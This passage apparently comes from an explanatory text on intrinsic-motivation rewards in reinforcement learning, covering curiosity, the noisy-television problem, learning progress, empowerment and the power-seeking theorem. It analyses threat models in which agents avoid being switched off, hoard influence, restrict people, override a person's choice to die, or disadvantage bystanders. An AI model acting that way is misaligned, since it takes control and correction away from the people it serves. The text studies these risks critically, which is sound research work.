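The bonus did less well at encouraging long plans. The level has six locked doors and four keys, each key opens only one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach that room, an agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. The agent did this only rarely and by luck.

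A good part of the improvement credited to new bonuses probably came from stronger learning algorithms. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning agent and found that the older pseudo-count matched the newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge, reaching 5,000 points. However, the comparison left out some techniques that had accompanied random network distillation.

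### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, had proposed rewarding the agent for *improvement* in its predictions instead of for its errors. If E is the prediction error, the reward is

i = E(before learning) − E(after learning)

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) expresses curiosity rewards in terms of data compression. An agent that discovers a regularity can store its observations in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is its reward. Data that the agent already compresses well, or cannot compress at all, is boring. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) equates interest with the steepness of the learning curve and applies the idea to infants, mathematicians, artists and comedians as well as machines.

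The improvement is hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to do it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple approximation that compares the model's error on an observation before and after an update.

Rewarding the drop in prediction error can go wrong if the error is measured on the observation the model has just trained on. Suppose a fair coin shows 0 or 1, and the model predicts 0.5. If each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the error on that result falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the agent receives a reward of 0.05. It receives about the same reward for the next toss, although the model can't learn to predict a fair coin. To avoid this, a designer has to measure the improvement on observations that the update did not use.

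### The noisy television

The best-known objection to rewarding an agent for prediction errors is that it would have no reason to stop watching a television that shows random images.

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. The formulas above use squared prediction error as a convenient substitute. Suppose the television shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step. Even an agent that knows these odds gets −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits of surprise every time. A maze next to the television has 50 corners, and each hides one of 64 equally likely pictures that never changes. The agent gets 6 bits of surprise the first time it looks round a corner and none when it looks there again.

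| | Surprise, first look | Surprise, later looks | Learning progress, first look | Learning progress, later looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the maze | 6 bits | 0 | 6 bits | 0 |
| Television | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 | 0 |

If walking between the two takes no time, an agent rewarded for surprise should explore the maze first, because new corners give more reward per step. In a life of 60 steps, it would spend 50 in the maze and 10 at the television. In a life of 10,000 steps, it would look to its designer like an ideal explorer for the first 50, then spend the remaining 9,950 at the television and get 39,800 of its 40,100 bits there.

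An agent rewarded for learning progress would also explore the maze, but would then have no reason to watch the television, or to do anything else. (If it did not know the odds at first, it would earn a little while working them out.)

A small weight on the curiosity bonus does not remove the problem. If each bit earns 0.01 and reaching the task's goal earns a one-time reward of 1, watching the television for 25 steps earns as much as reaching the goal.

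Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. Agents using Pathak's learned features were affected too. Those features filter out changes the agent doesn't cause, such as the movement of leaves, but they don't filter out the channel changes because the agent causes them.

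Belikov calls learned features of this kind an easy workaround for noise. That may be true when the noise is unrelated to the agent, but the remote-control experiment shows that these features are unreliable when the agent can produce the noise itself.

The noisy-television problem can also arise when nobody has put a television in the environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, the agent therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it across, and the two rooms look very different. Its prediction error stayed high there, and it averaged only 400 points.

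### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden met the same problem while training an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything important. His account appears in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. To encourage exploration, his program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and compared the current screen with them at each step. If no stored screen was within a set distance of the current one, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

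This worked at first. The agent left its starting room and went outdoors, but then it stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Each element repeats, but the combinations keep changing. Ten objects with four positions each can produce over a million different screens. The agent could get reward more easily by watching them than by walking to the next town.

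Whidden raised the novelty threshold, so a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer earned one, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

The fix was easy because the cause was visible on the screen. But the threshold measures how much of the picture has changed, not how much the change matters. Progress in the game depends on cutting down certain small trees that block the path, and a threshold that ignores moving flowers could also ignore a missing tree. The agent could be given descriptions, such as "flowers are present", instead of pixels. Dharna and colleagues doubt that this would end the problem, because the agent could look for endless novelty in the descriptions.

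### Fifty-four environments without a score

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested curiosity on its own in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. The agents learned from pixels, and their only reward was the error in predicting the features of the next observation. The researchers used the game score only afterwards, to measure how well the agents had played.

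They also hid the end-of-episode signal from the agent, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

Most of the game scores rose during training. The curious agent outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games with features from the inverse model, and in 70% with features from a random, untrained network. Beating random play is a low standard, but in some games the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score.

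In Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It did this after the researchers increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, which made training more stable. More optimisation pressure therefore produced better play by the standards of the game. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, and another robot learned to keep two balls in the air.

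In two-player Pong, one curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game software could handle. The background then began changing colour at random, and the paddles stopped responding.

### Why curiosity looked like skill

In Breakout, a reward for prediction error can produce good play. As the ball removes bricks, the pattern of the remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. To keep seeing something new, the agent has to keep hitting the ball, and hitting bricks also earns points.

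The same arrangement explains why the agent avoided dying. It received no penalty for dying, but dying sent it back to the start, where it could predict almost everything. If it takes 100 familiar steps to get back to where it was, dying reduces the value of what lies ahead to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what it was with a discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.999, the figure is 90%. A more far-sighted agent would therefore have less reason to avoid dying, because it can always play its way back.

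In Mario, new scenery lies to the right, beyond the enemies and pits, so the agent has to learn to get past them. Burda and colleagues attribute the match between curiosity and score to game designers, who arrange a game so that players keep seeing new things as they improve. The designers had already done much of the reward design when they decided where to put those new things.

Even in Atari games, curiosity does not always lead to a higher score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could score lower than a random one, either because the score had little to do with exploring or because the agent explored badly.

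The study provides little evidence about worlds that nobody designed for a player. If dying in Mario led to a random new level, the same reward would favour dying. A real robot that drives off a roof does not return to the start, and if it has never fallen before, it has had no chance to learn that the result is dull. Dangerous situations can be especially attractive because they are rare, as with the skull and the laser gates. Seeking novelty also does not lead a household robot to clean the kitchen. A curious robot could learn a lot by dropping plates, at least until it could predict how they break.

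Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-television problem in the games they tested, so they had to build an environment to demonstrate it. Two months later, in their random-network paper, they reported the problem at the doorways of Montezuma's Revenge. Not seeing a failure in dozens of games was therefore weak evidence that it would not occur even in other games.

### A very strong curious agent

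An agent that is good enough at maximising surprise can create its own noise without finding a television. It could toss a coin, shuffle the parcels or run a random-number generator. Better planning would get it to the noise sooner, and a longer horizon would increase the total reward it expects from the noise.

Rewards for learning something avoid this failure. Laurent Orseau described the extreme case in 2011, the *knowledge-seeking agent*, a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power. The agent starts with a list of all the computable worlds it might be in, each with a probability, and chooses the actions it expects to rule out as much of the list as possible. The original version assumed worlds without chance. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended it to random worlds and proved that the agent does not treat noise as information.

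The reason is that the agent can only learn once which world it is in. If there are 16 equally likely worlds, finding out which one it is in provides 4 bits of information. That is the most the agent can expect to gain over its whole life. An agent rewarded for surprise gets 4 bits from the television at every step.

Ring and Orseau (2011) asked whether such agents would deceive themselves. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses. An agent that maximises an external reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward at every step. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something perfectly predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box, because it already knows what it has set the box to show. Of the four types of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved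 entirely as intended.

The result concerns an ideal agent that judges every plan by the information it would actually gain. A trained agent instead receives a reward computed from its predictions, and it might find a way to raise that reward without learning anything, as in the coin example above.

A reward for learning the *laws* of a world runs out, but a reward for information about its current *state* does not. Belikov considers an agent that has the second kind of reward and a fair die. The agent cannot predict the result of a throw, so it gains log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, each time it sees one, and it can keep throwing for ever. Belikov calls this behaviour "camping on a toy" and thinks that changes to the agent probably cannot fix it.

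He proposes to change the environment instead. His agents would lose energy with every action, and low energy would make their movements weaker or less reliable, so they would have to leave their toy to find food. People stop playing video games they enjoy for similar reasons. The experiment has not yet been done, and the change would give an agent a reason to find food, but not to do anything useful. It would also fail if the agent could get energy and its toy in the same place.

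Some recent theories reward unpredictability deliberately. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares several, including the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent tries to take as many different paths through actions and states as it can. Its reward at each step is

αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s, a)

Here H(A|s) is the unpredictability of the agent's own action, H(S′|s, a) is the unpredictability of what follows from it, and α and β are weights. Such agents avoid dying because there is no further variety after death, and in simulations their behaviour looks goal-directed. But the television contributes 4β at every step, so when β is positive, the agent is meant to seek the noise that other designers try to filter out.

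Kiefer also describes *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent scores a plan by adding together how much information it expects to gain and how well the observations it expects fit its preferences. The agent therefore weighs curiosity against other aims, and curiosity matters less as uncertainty falls. In many simulations, however, researchers specify the preferences much as they would specify a reward.

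A learning-progress reward fails under strong optimisation once the agent has learned everything it can, because every policy, including harmful ones, then earns 0 and is therefore optimal. Until then, the policies that learn fastest earn the most, and whether they are acceptable depends on what the agent does to the things it studies. Adding a task reward gives the agent something to do after the curiosity reward runs out, but its behaviour then depends on how good the task reward is.

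### Whether a curious AI would protect people

Some people have suggested that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest approach was to build an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that it would favour humanity because a world with people in it is much more interesting than one without. Schmidhuber has made a similar prediction for years. He expects curious machines to be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understand them.

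The argument has some force. An agent that destroys something unique before studying it loses information, and an agent with a long horizon would count that as a loss. People also keep producing new inventions, languages and works of art, so an agent would take longer to run out of things to learn from them than from a maze.

But whether an AI would find people interesting depends on which formula it maximises. An agent rewarded for surprise would find people less interesting than a random-number generator, because their behaviour is partly predictable. An agent rewarded for learning progress would find them interesting until it could predict them as well as it ever would. Schmidhuber's qualification follows from his own theory, in which familiar beauty is boring. Even while the AI was still learning to predict people, they would have to be more interesting than anything else it could make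 from the same land, energy and materials, not just more interesting than an empty planet.

An AI could also find people interesting and still treat them badly. The writer Scott Alexander replied to Musk in 2023 that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit. Researchers learn about an animal by infecting it, isolating it or switching off one of its genes. An AI that wanted to understand people could learn much from famines, wars and children raised in controlled conditions. It might keep only as many people as its experiments required, and restrict their freedom to make results easier to compare.

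Musk and Schmidhuber's argument is therefore a better reason to think that a curious AI might not kill everyone immediately than to think that people would live well under it. Designers could add a penalty for harming people, but people's safety would then depend on that penalty rather than on the AI's curiosity, and the designers would have to write it without gaps like those that agents found in the rewards for racing, driving and cleaning.

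## Empowerment rewards

An agent rewarded for empowerment, its influence over what it will see, gains nothing from watching a television that shows random pictures, because its actions do not affect the pictures. A working remote control with 16 channels would give it 4 bits of empowerment. The agent can still earn this reward when it has nothing left to learn, because empowerment depends on what it could do next rather than on what it has already seen.

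Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted one utility function that would suit any animal or robot. Sugar keeps a bacterium alive long enough to reach other places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options of most kinds. Othello players improved when they discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player. In each case, having more options tends to help, whatever happens next.

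### Counting options in bits

Counting an agent's actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as a message, the world as a noisy channel, and the agent's later observation as what arrives at the other end. The *mutual information* between the actions A and the final state S′ is the number of bits that the final state carries, on average, about the actions:

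I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about the final state before one knows what the agent did, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the *capacity* of the channel, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can achieve:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The agent starts in state s, A is a sequence of n actions, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence.

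If every action has a certain result, H(S′|A) is 0 and empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a large square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put:

| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from the open centre | Empowerment | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
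| 3 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 10 | 3.32 bits |

The maximum in the formula matters even in this simple case. In the corner, two of the five actions run into a wall and have the same result as staying put. A robot that chose all five equally often would stay where it was 60% of the time, and its final position would carry only 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to make the three outcomes equally likely.

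Noise lowers empowerment. A lever with two positions gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment if a lamp always follows it, 0.53 bits if the lamp follows it 90% of the time, and 0 bits if the lamp follows it half the time.

The agent works out how much influence it *could* have from each state it might enter next, without carrying out all these sequences, and moves to the state with the highest value. On the grid, the robot would walk away from the corner until it was far enough from the walls, and would then gain nothing by moving.

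Klyubin and colleagues measured influence only through the agent's own sensors. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the result, this influence does not count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as covering both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. Many later researchers make an important change by using the state of the world instead of the sensor reading.

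### Estimating it from pixels

The standard method for computing channel capacity goes through every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences. Images make the computation even harder, because even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the enumeration by writing the same mutual information the other way round:

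I(A; S′ | s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′, s)

The last term is how uncertain one remains about the agent's actions after seeing where it started and where it ended up. Nobody knows this quantity in a complicated environment, but a neural network can learn to guess the actions from the two states. Call its guess q(a|s, s′). On average, no guess can do better than the true probabilities, so

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A|s) + average of log₂ q(a|s, s′)

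Suppose the robot in the corner chooses evenly among its three distinct moves. If the network always identifies the right move, the estimate is 1.58 bits, which is exact. If it gives the right move a probability of 0.8 each time, the estimate is 1.58 − 0.32 = 1.26 bits.

Training alternates between two steps. The guessing network learns from the agent's past experience, and the agent's choice of sequences shifts towards those that the network can tell apart. A further network learns to output the resulting empowerment directly, so that the agent does not have to repeat the process in every state. (This last network is only fitted to the others, so the guarantee that the estimate is never too high does not extend to it.)

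In environments small enough for the exact calculation, both methods give the highest empowerment at the centre of a large room, at the crossing of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms.

Any estimate of empowerment depends on how well the agent knows its surroundings. Salge and his colleagues point out that a region can look noisy just because the agent has not explored it. An agent that maximises its current estimate would then avoid the region, even though exploring it might have increased the agent's influence.

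### What empowered agents do

Mohamed and Rezende's agents had no external reward and a horizon of five steps, yet they behaved sensibly in several small worlds. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent walled off a corridor and survived. In a simulation with a predator, the agent learned to escape, because being caught moved it to a random place that it could not influence.

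An agent that maximises empowerment can also balance a pendulum upside down without being rewarded for balancing. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, showed that when an agent's actions are weak, its empowerment depends on how sensitive the future is to those actions. A pendulum at the top of its swing is very sensitive, since a slight push decides which way it falls. The agent therefore moves the pendulum there and keeps it there.

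Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents rebuild their surroundings. The world, inspired by Minecraft, consisted of blocks that an agent could pick up, put down or destroy. Before each move, the agent tried 1,000 random 15-step action sequences in an exact model of the world and counted the different locations they led to. It then took the action that led to the highest count.

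The researchers put three kinds of agent into the same small world for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build a staircase. One that could fly treated blocks as obstacles and cleared a shaft through the middle. An agent that could neither fly nor climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of any hole it dug. It still counted the places it could reach by digging as options.

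In another world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed, often within 50 turns. It had no explicit goal to build a bridge or stay alive. It avoided the lava only because a dead agent has no influence, and so its empowerment is 0.

These results are impressive for a reward that specifies no task, and most game scores would not have produced all of them. But the worlds that the climbing and flying agents rebuilt usually gave other kinds of agent less empowerment than they gave their builders, and suited other bodies only by accident.

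### A larger world

An agent with a longer horizon has less to gain in a closed room. In a room of 10 by 10 cells, a robot that looks 18 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands, and every policy is equally good. Outdoors, the number of reachable states keeps growing as the horizon lengthens. An agent that looks a year ahead could earn money, rent computers and persuade people, and use all of these to get more.

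An empowerment reward directly rewards an agent for having influence, whereas most rewards give it a reason to seek influence only as a means of earning something else. The agent that built a bridge to reach more of the map would have the same reason to break a lock, and the agent that avoided lava would have the same reason to avoid being switched off. These conflicts with people did not arise in the block world because nobody else needed the blocks or could switch the agent off.

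Klyubin and colleagues write that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to where its actions have more effect or by changing its own sensors and actuators. The agents in the block world could move and rearrange blocks, but they could not change their sensors or actuators. A program with internet access might be able to use both methods, since any machine it can control adds to the actions it can take.

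Other people would be a problem for an agent rewarded for empowerment. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that when simulated agents share a space, interacting with an unpredictable agent lowers empowerment, so each agent keeps its distance and avoids collisions. A weak agent can only respond by avoiding others, but a strong agent could instead make people more predictable by restricting what they do.

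Arguably, the reward would lead to duller behaviour. A sequence of n actions, each chosen from k, can carry at most n × log₂ k bits, so three steps with five possible actions are worth at most 6.97 bits. Suppose the robot has a notepad that records every move. Each of the 125 three-step sequences then leaves a different record and so leads to a different final state. The robot therefore has the maximum of 6.97 bits in every cell, including the corner, and has no reason to explore or build anything.

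Jacob Cannell accepts a version of this point in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), one of the main defences of empowerment as a goal for AI. He observes that a simple mirror, or a command that echoes what the agent types, gives it a great deal of control over its own input, and he suggests measuring influence over the state of the world instead. That helps with the mirror, but a notepad is part of the world, so influence over what is written in it still counts. Designers can leave the notepad out of the calculation, as Salge and colleagues did when they counted only the agent's location. But they then have to decide which parts of the world matter, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

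A robot with a notepad would not necessarily be harmless either. If its return is the sum of its empowerment over a long future, it has to protect the notepad, the power supply and itself from anyone who might take them away. It also has a reason to acquire more actuators if it can, because they would raise the maximum empowerment it can reach.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the companion paper by Klyubin and colleagues, has a more modest title. Keeping one's options open is good advice for choosing between plans that are otherwise equally good, but an agent rewarded only for empowerment has no other basis for comparing plans.

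### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their POWER is the return an agent could expect if somebody drew its reward function at random and it then acted optimally:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best return available from state s under the reward function R. The formula leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front makes values comparable across discount factors γ.

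Turner and colleagues also gave counterexamples to empowerment. One kind depends on the horizon, the number of steps ahead the agent looks. Suppose a robot has to alternate between a hall and either of two side rooms. From the hall, it can be in two places after an odd number of steps but only one after an even number. Its empowerment is therefore 1 bit for every odd horizon and 0 for every even one, although its situation is the same.

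Empowerment can also miss differences in the routes available to an agent. Suppose a robot passes through a red or a blue room and finishes in a garden or a yard. In one building, the red room leads only to the garden and the blue room only to the yard. In a second building, each room leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether one looks one step ahead or two, because the robot can reach two places at each step. But only the second building lets the robot combine either room with either ending. If each of the four places has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best route earns 1.23 on average in the first building and 1.33 in the second.

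Klyubin and colleagues note that one can replace the final observation with the whole sequence of observations, which deals with this second case. The robot then has 1 bit of empowerment in the first building, where it can follow two routes, and 2 bits in the second, where it can follow four. However, neither this change nor replacing empowerment with POWER makes the reward safer. An agent trained to maximise POWER would also be trained to seek power, although POWER is a better measure of it than empowerment.

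### The power-seeking theorem

Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study agents with ordinary rewards. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in a state the agent reaches by staying on. An optimal agent therefore stays on for three quarters of these reward functions.

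The theorem generalises this count. Whenever one choice leaves open a set of futures that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, and more besides, optimal policies make that choice for at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
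- Rewards belong to states, and the futures on the two sides match closely enough for one to rearrange the rewards between them.
- "Most reward functions" refers to a count of these rearrangements, not to the rewards that people are likely to write.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement that the agent act optimally. They showed that similar tendencies hold for many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect the agent to different outcomes.

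The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges and do not establish what people often take from them. Showing that an agent keeps more options open in a finite model falls far short of showing that it is likely to disempower humanity. For instance, staying switched on is a very mild form of power. An agent might prefer it to being switched off and still have no reason to fight for it if fighting greatly reduced its reward.

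Another weakness is that the theorem counts reward functions made by shuffling numbers among states, whereas developers choose one that they expect to produce useful behaviour. They could choose from the quarter of cases in which the agent lets them switch it off. The theorem does suggest that they would have to do this deliberately, because a reward chosen without considering shutdown is more likely to favour staying on.

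This debate matters less for an empowerment reward than for most others. Thorstad criticises the step from an arbitrary reward to the pursuit of power, and the argument that an empowerment reward leads to the pursuit of power doesn't need that step.

### Rewarding a person's empowerment

The natural fix is to reward an AI for somebody else's empowerment. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) describes an assistant that earned reward for increasing the influence of a person's actions, so it did not have to work out what the person wanted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a copilot trained partly on this reward helped people keep the craft stable and land it. But when the empowerment reward had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

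In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues made the approach practical in larger environments by using learned representations to estimate the person's influence. They tested their assistant in settings that included the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Like Du and colleagues, they measured *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information under the actions the person tends to take, rather than its maximum over all the ways she could act.

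Cannell also cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase the number of states a second agent could reach. The assistant opened doors for the agent. With a short horizon, it also blocked the agent from entering a narrow tunnel, where the agent would temporarily have had fewer choices. The tunnel led to a large reward that the assistant had no information about. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved aside.

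This result supports Cannell's general case for human empowerment. People want very different things, but in the long run almost all of them are better placed to get what they want if they are healthy, well informed, rich and free to act. He concludes that an AI does not need a detailed model of human values and can aim to empower people instead. He expresses the idea in terms of discounting. Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on be the future states of the world, V the person's real values and P her power. As the discount factor γ approaches 1,

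the plan with the highest P(w₀) + γP(w₁) + γ²P(w₂) + …

approaches

the plan with the highest V(w₀) + γV(w₁) + γ²V(w₂) + …

If this is right, empowerment is an unusual proxy reward because it gets better as the agent looks further ahead, whereas the boat in the lagoon and the robot with its parcel did worse with a longer horizon.

The power-seeking theorem shows that optimal policies for many goals tend to pass through states with more options, but it does not establish that one plan is nearly the best for all of those goals. Suppose one woman wants to build a school and another wants to buy a boat. Both should save money first, but their plans will differ once they have to spend it.

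An assistant rewarded only for how much its owner could still buy has no reason to spend her money. If her savings grow by 5% a year, waiting another year always increases what she could buy. After 50 years, she would have bought nothing, though she could afford about 11 times as much as at the start.

### Objections to maximising human empowerment

Charlie Steiner raised this problem in a comment on Cannell's essay, and Cannell largely accepts it. An AI that optimised purely for someone's long-term empowerment would object to an expensive dinner. Cannell proposes combining empowerment for the long term with learned human values for the short term, which is why the title includes the word "almost". He thinks short-term values are much easier to learn.

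But then somebody has to decide where the short term ends. Another reader argues that setting the cutoff too early leads to a hovering spacecraft, and setting it too late leads to hoarding. Cannell replies that the copilot hovered because of its settings and that the game was too short to be informative. He says that with limited fuel and years of missions ahead, landing safely would keep more options open than hovering until the craft crashed. He is probably right about that game, but in his version the copilot lands because fuel is limited, not because the reward favours landing in itself. If a pilot wanted to retire from flying, the reward would still favour her keeping her licence.

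Many ordinary decisions are meant to close off options, such as making promises, having children and going on long voyages. The reader's examples include a protester who lets others tie him to a tree, and tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip. Cannell answers that many of these decisions exchange one kind of power for another. The tourists, for example, spend money but gain social influence because the trip makes a good story. This explanation seems strained, because if any choice can count as a gain in some kind of power, an assistant can no longer use the measure to decide which choices to support.

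The hardest case is a person who no longer wants to live. A commenter, JenniferRM, imagines deciding that she has had enough after 500 years of exploring and proving theorems. An AI that maximised her empowerment would try to stop her from dying, because death would reduce her empowerment to 0. Cannell agrees that it would, and counts this in favour of his view. He imagines a man who wants to die because of a brain tumour. The man would not have wanted to die before he fell ill, and would probably prefer a cure if he could have one.

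Cannell's example is convincing for someone whose wish comes from a treatable illness. JenniferRM's case is different because her decision is calm and considered, and several countries allow euthanasia in some circumstances. She also points out that the same reward penalises *any* loss of power, including a small one she chooses freely. If she has to argue with the AI about it or overpower it, the reward has not given her control.

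Steiner also worries that the AI would change what people want. He compares changing values to water running downhill. Too many rivers lead to the sea, and water in the sea has lost track of where it started. People with very different values could all end up wanting power for its own sake, because such people spend less of it. Cannell gives three replies:

- An AI that is much more capable than people would gain more by producing wealth for them than by making them better at producing it.
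- It has to preserve a person's identity, or it would no longer be empowering the same person.
- Empowering people includes giving them power over the AI.

The second reply is weaker than it looks because, as Steiner says, an AI searching for the most powerful future person would treat identity as a limit to work around. It could change anything its test for identity does not check. Cannell himself expects the AI to alter people's minds eventually, though he thinks the changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

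Another commenter describes a larger-scale version of the robot's notepad, a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each sequence of her actions leads to a different universe, so her empowerment is as high as it can be. But she can't tell which actions lead to which universe, so she can't choose a good one.

Cannell discusses a similar problem elsewhere in the essay. Anyone could type a string of characters right now that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts this money as already theirs, although nobody could work out what to type. He suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach with its limited ability to compute. The encrypting box would then be worthless to the person in front of it, but this approach requires a good model of what people can work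 out.

Cannell also concedes that an AI that wants to empower people would first seek power for itself, because it can help them more once it has money, computers and influence. A selfish AI would do the same. He expects the two to behave alike for a long time, which would make testing difficult. He suggests telling them apart by examining their internal workings or by running them in a simulated world.

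### Whose empowerment counts

An AI could empower one person, a company, all of humanity, or animals too. One commenter had no idea how somebody should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Cannell leans towards a broad definition, but he is not sure how to add up the empowerment of different people.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens when the reward includes only one of the people affected. They built 5-by-5 grids with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one on reaching it. The assistant, which did not know the goals, was trained either on the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or on progress towards the goal it inferred from the user's movements.

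They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less, out of 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant could do | Reward for the user's empowerment | Reward for the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
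| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander even though its reward did not specify harm. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user.

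More ability did not always make things worse. When the assistant could move any box, it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. This is some evidence against the simple view that failures grow with an agent's abilities, at least for the empowerment reward.

The 27% in the last row may be low because of a simplification in how the assistant estimated the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate assumed that the bystander moved at random. An assistant with a better model of the bystander might find that freezing it gives the user more room.

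In a preliminary test, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The rate of 106 in 110 is far higher than the rates for the empowerment reward in the main experiment, so none of these rates reliably shows how often such harm would occur elsewhere.

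The grids are tiny, and the simulated bystander never learned to respond to the assistant. But space and resources are often scarce outside the grid too. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team cannot find one. Adding everyone's empowerment together requires a weight for each person, and there is no neutral way to choose the weights. The assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander could take.

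### Counting goals people can reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a measure that addresses several of these problems in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Instead of counting states that a person's actions could lead to, they consider a wide range of goals she might have and ask how likely she would be to achieve each one. In simplified form, her power is

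log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of (probability of achieving g)^ζ

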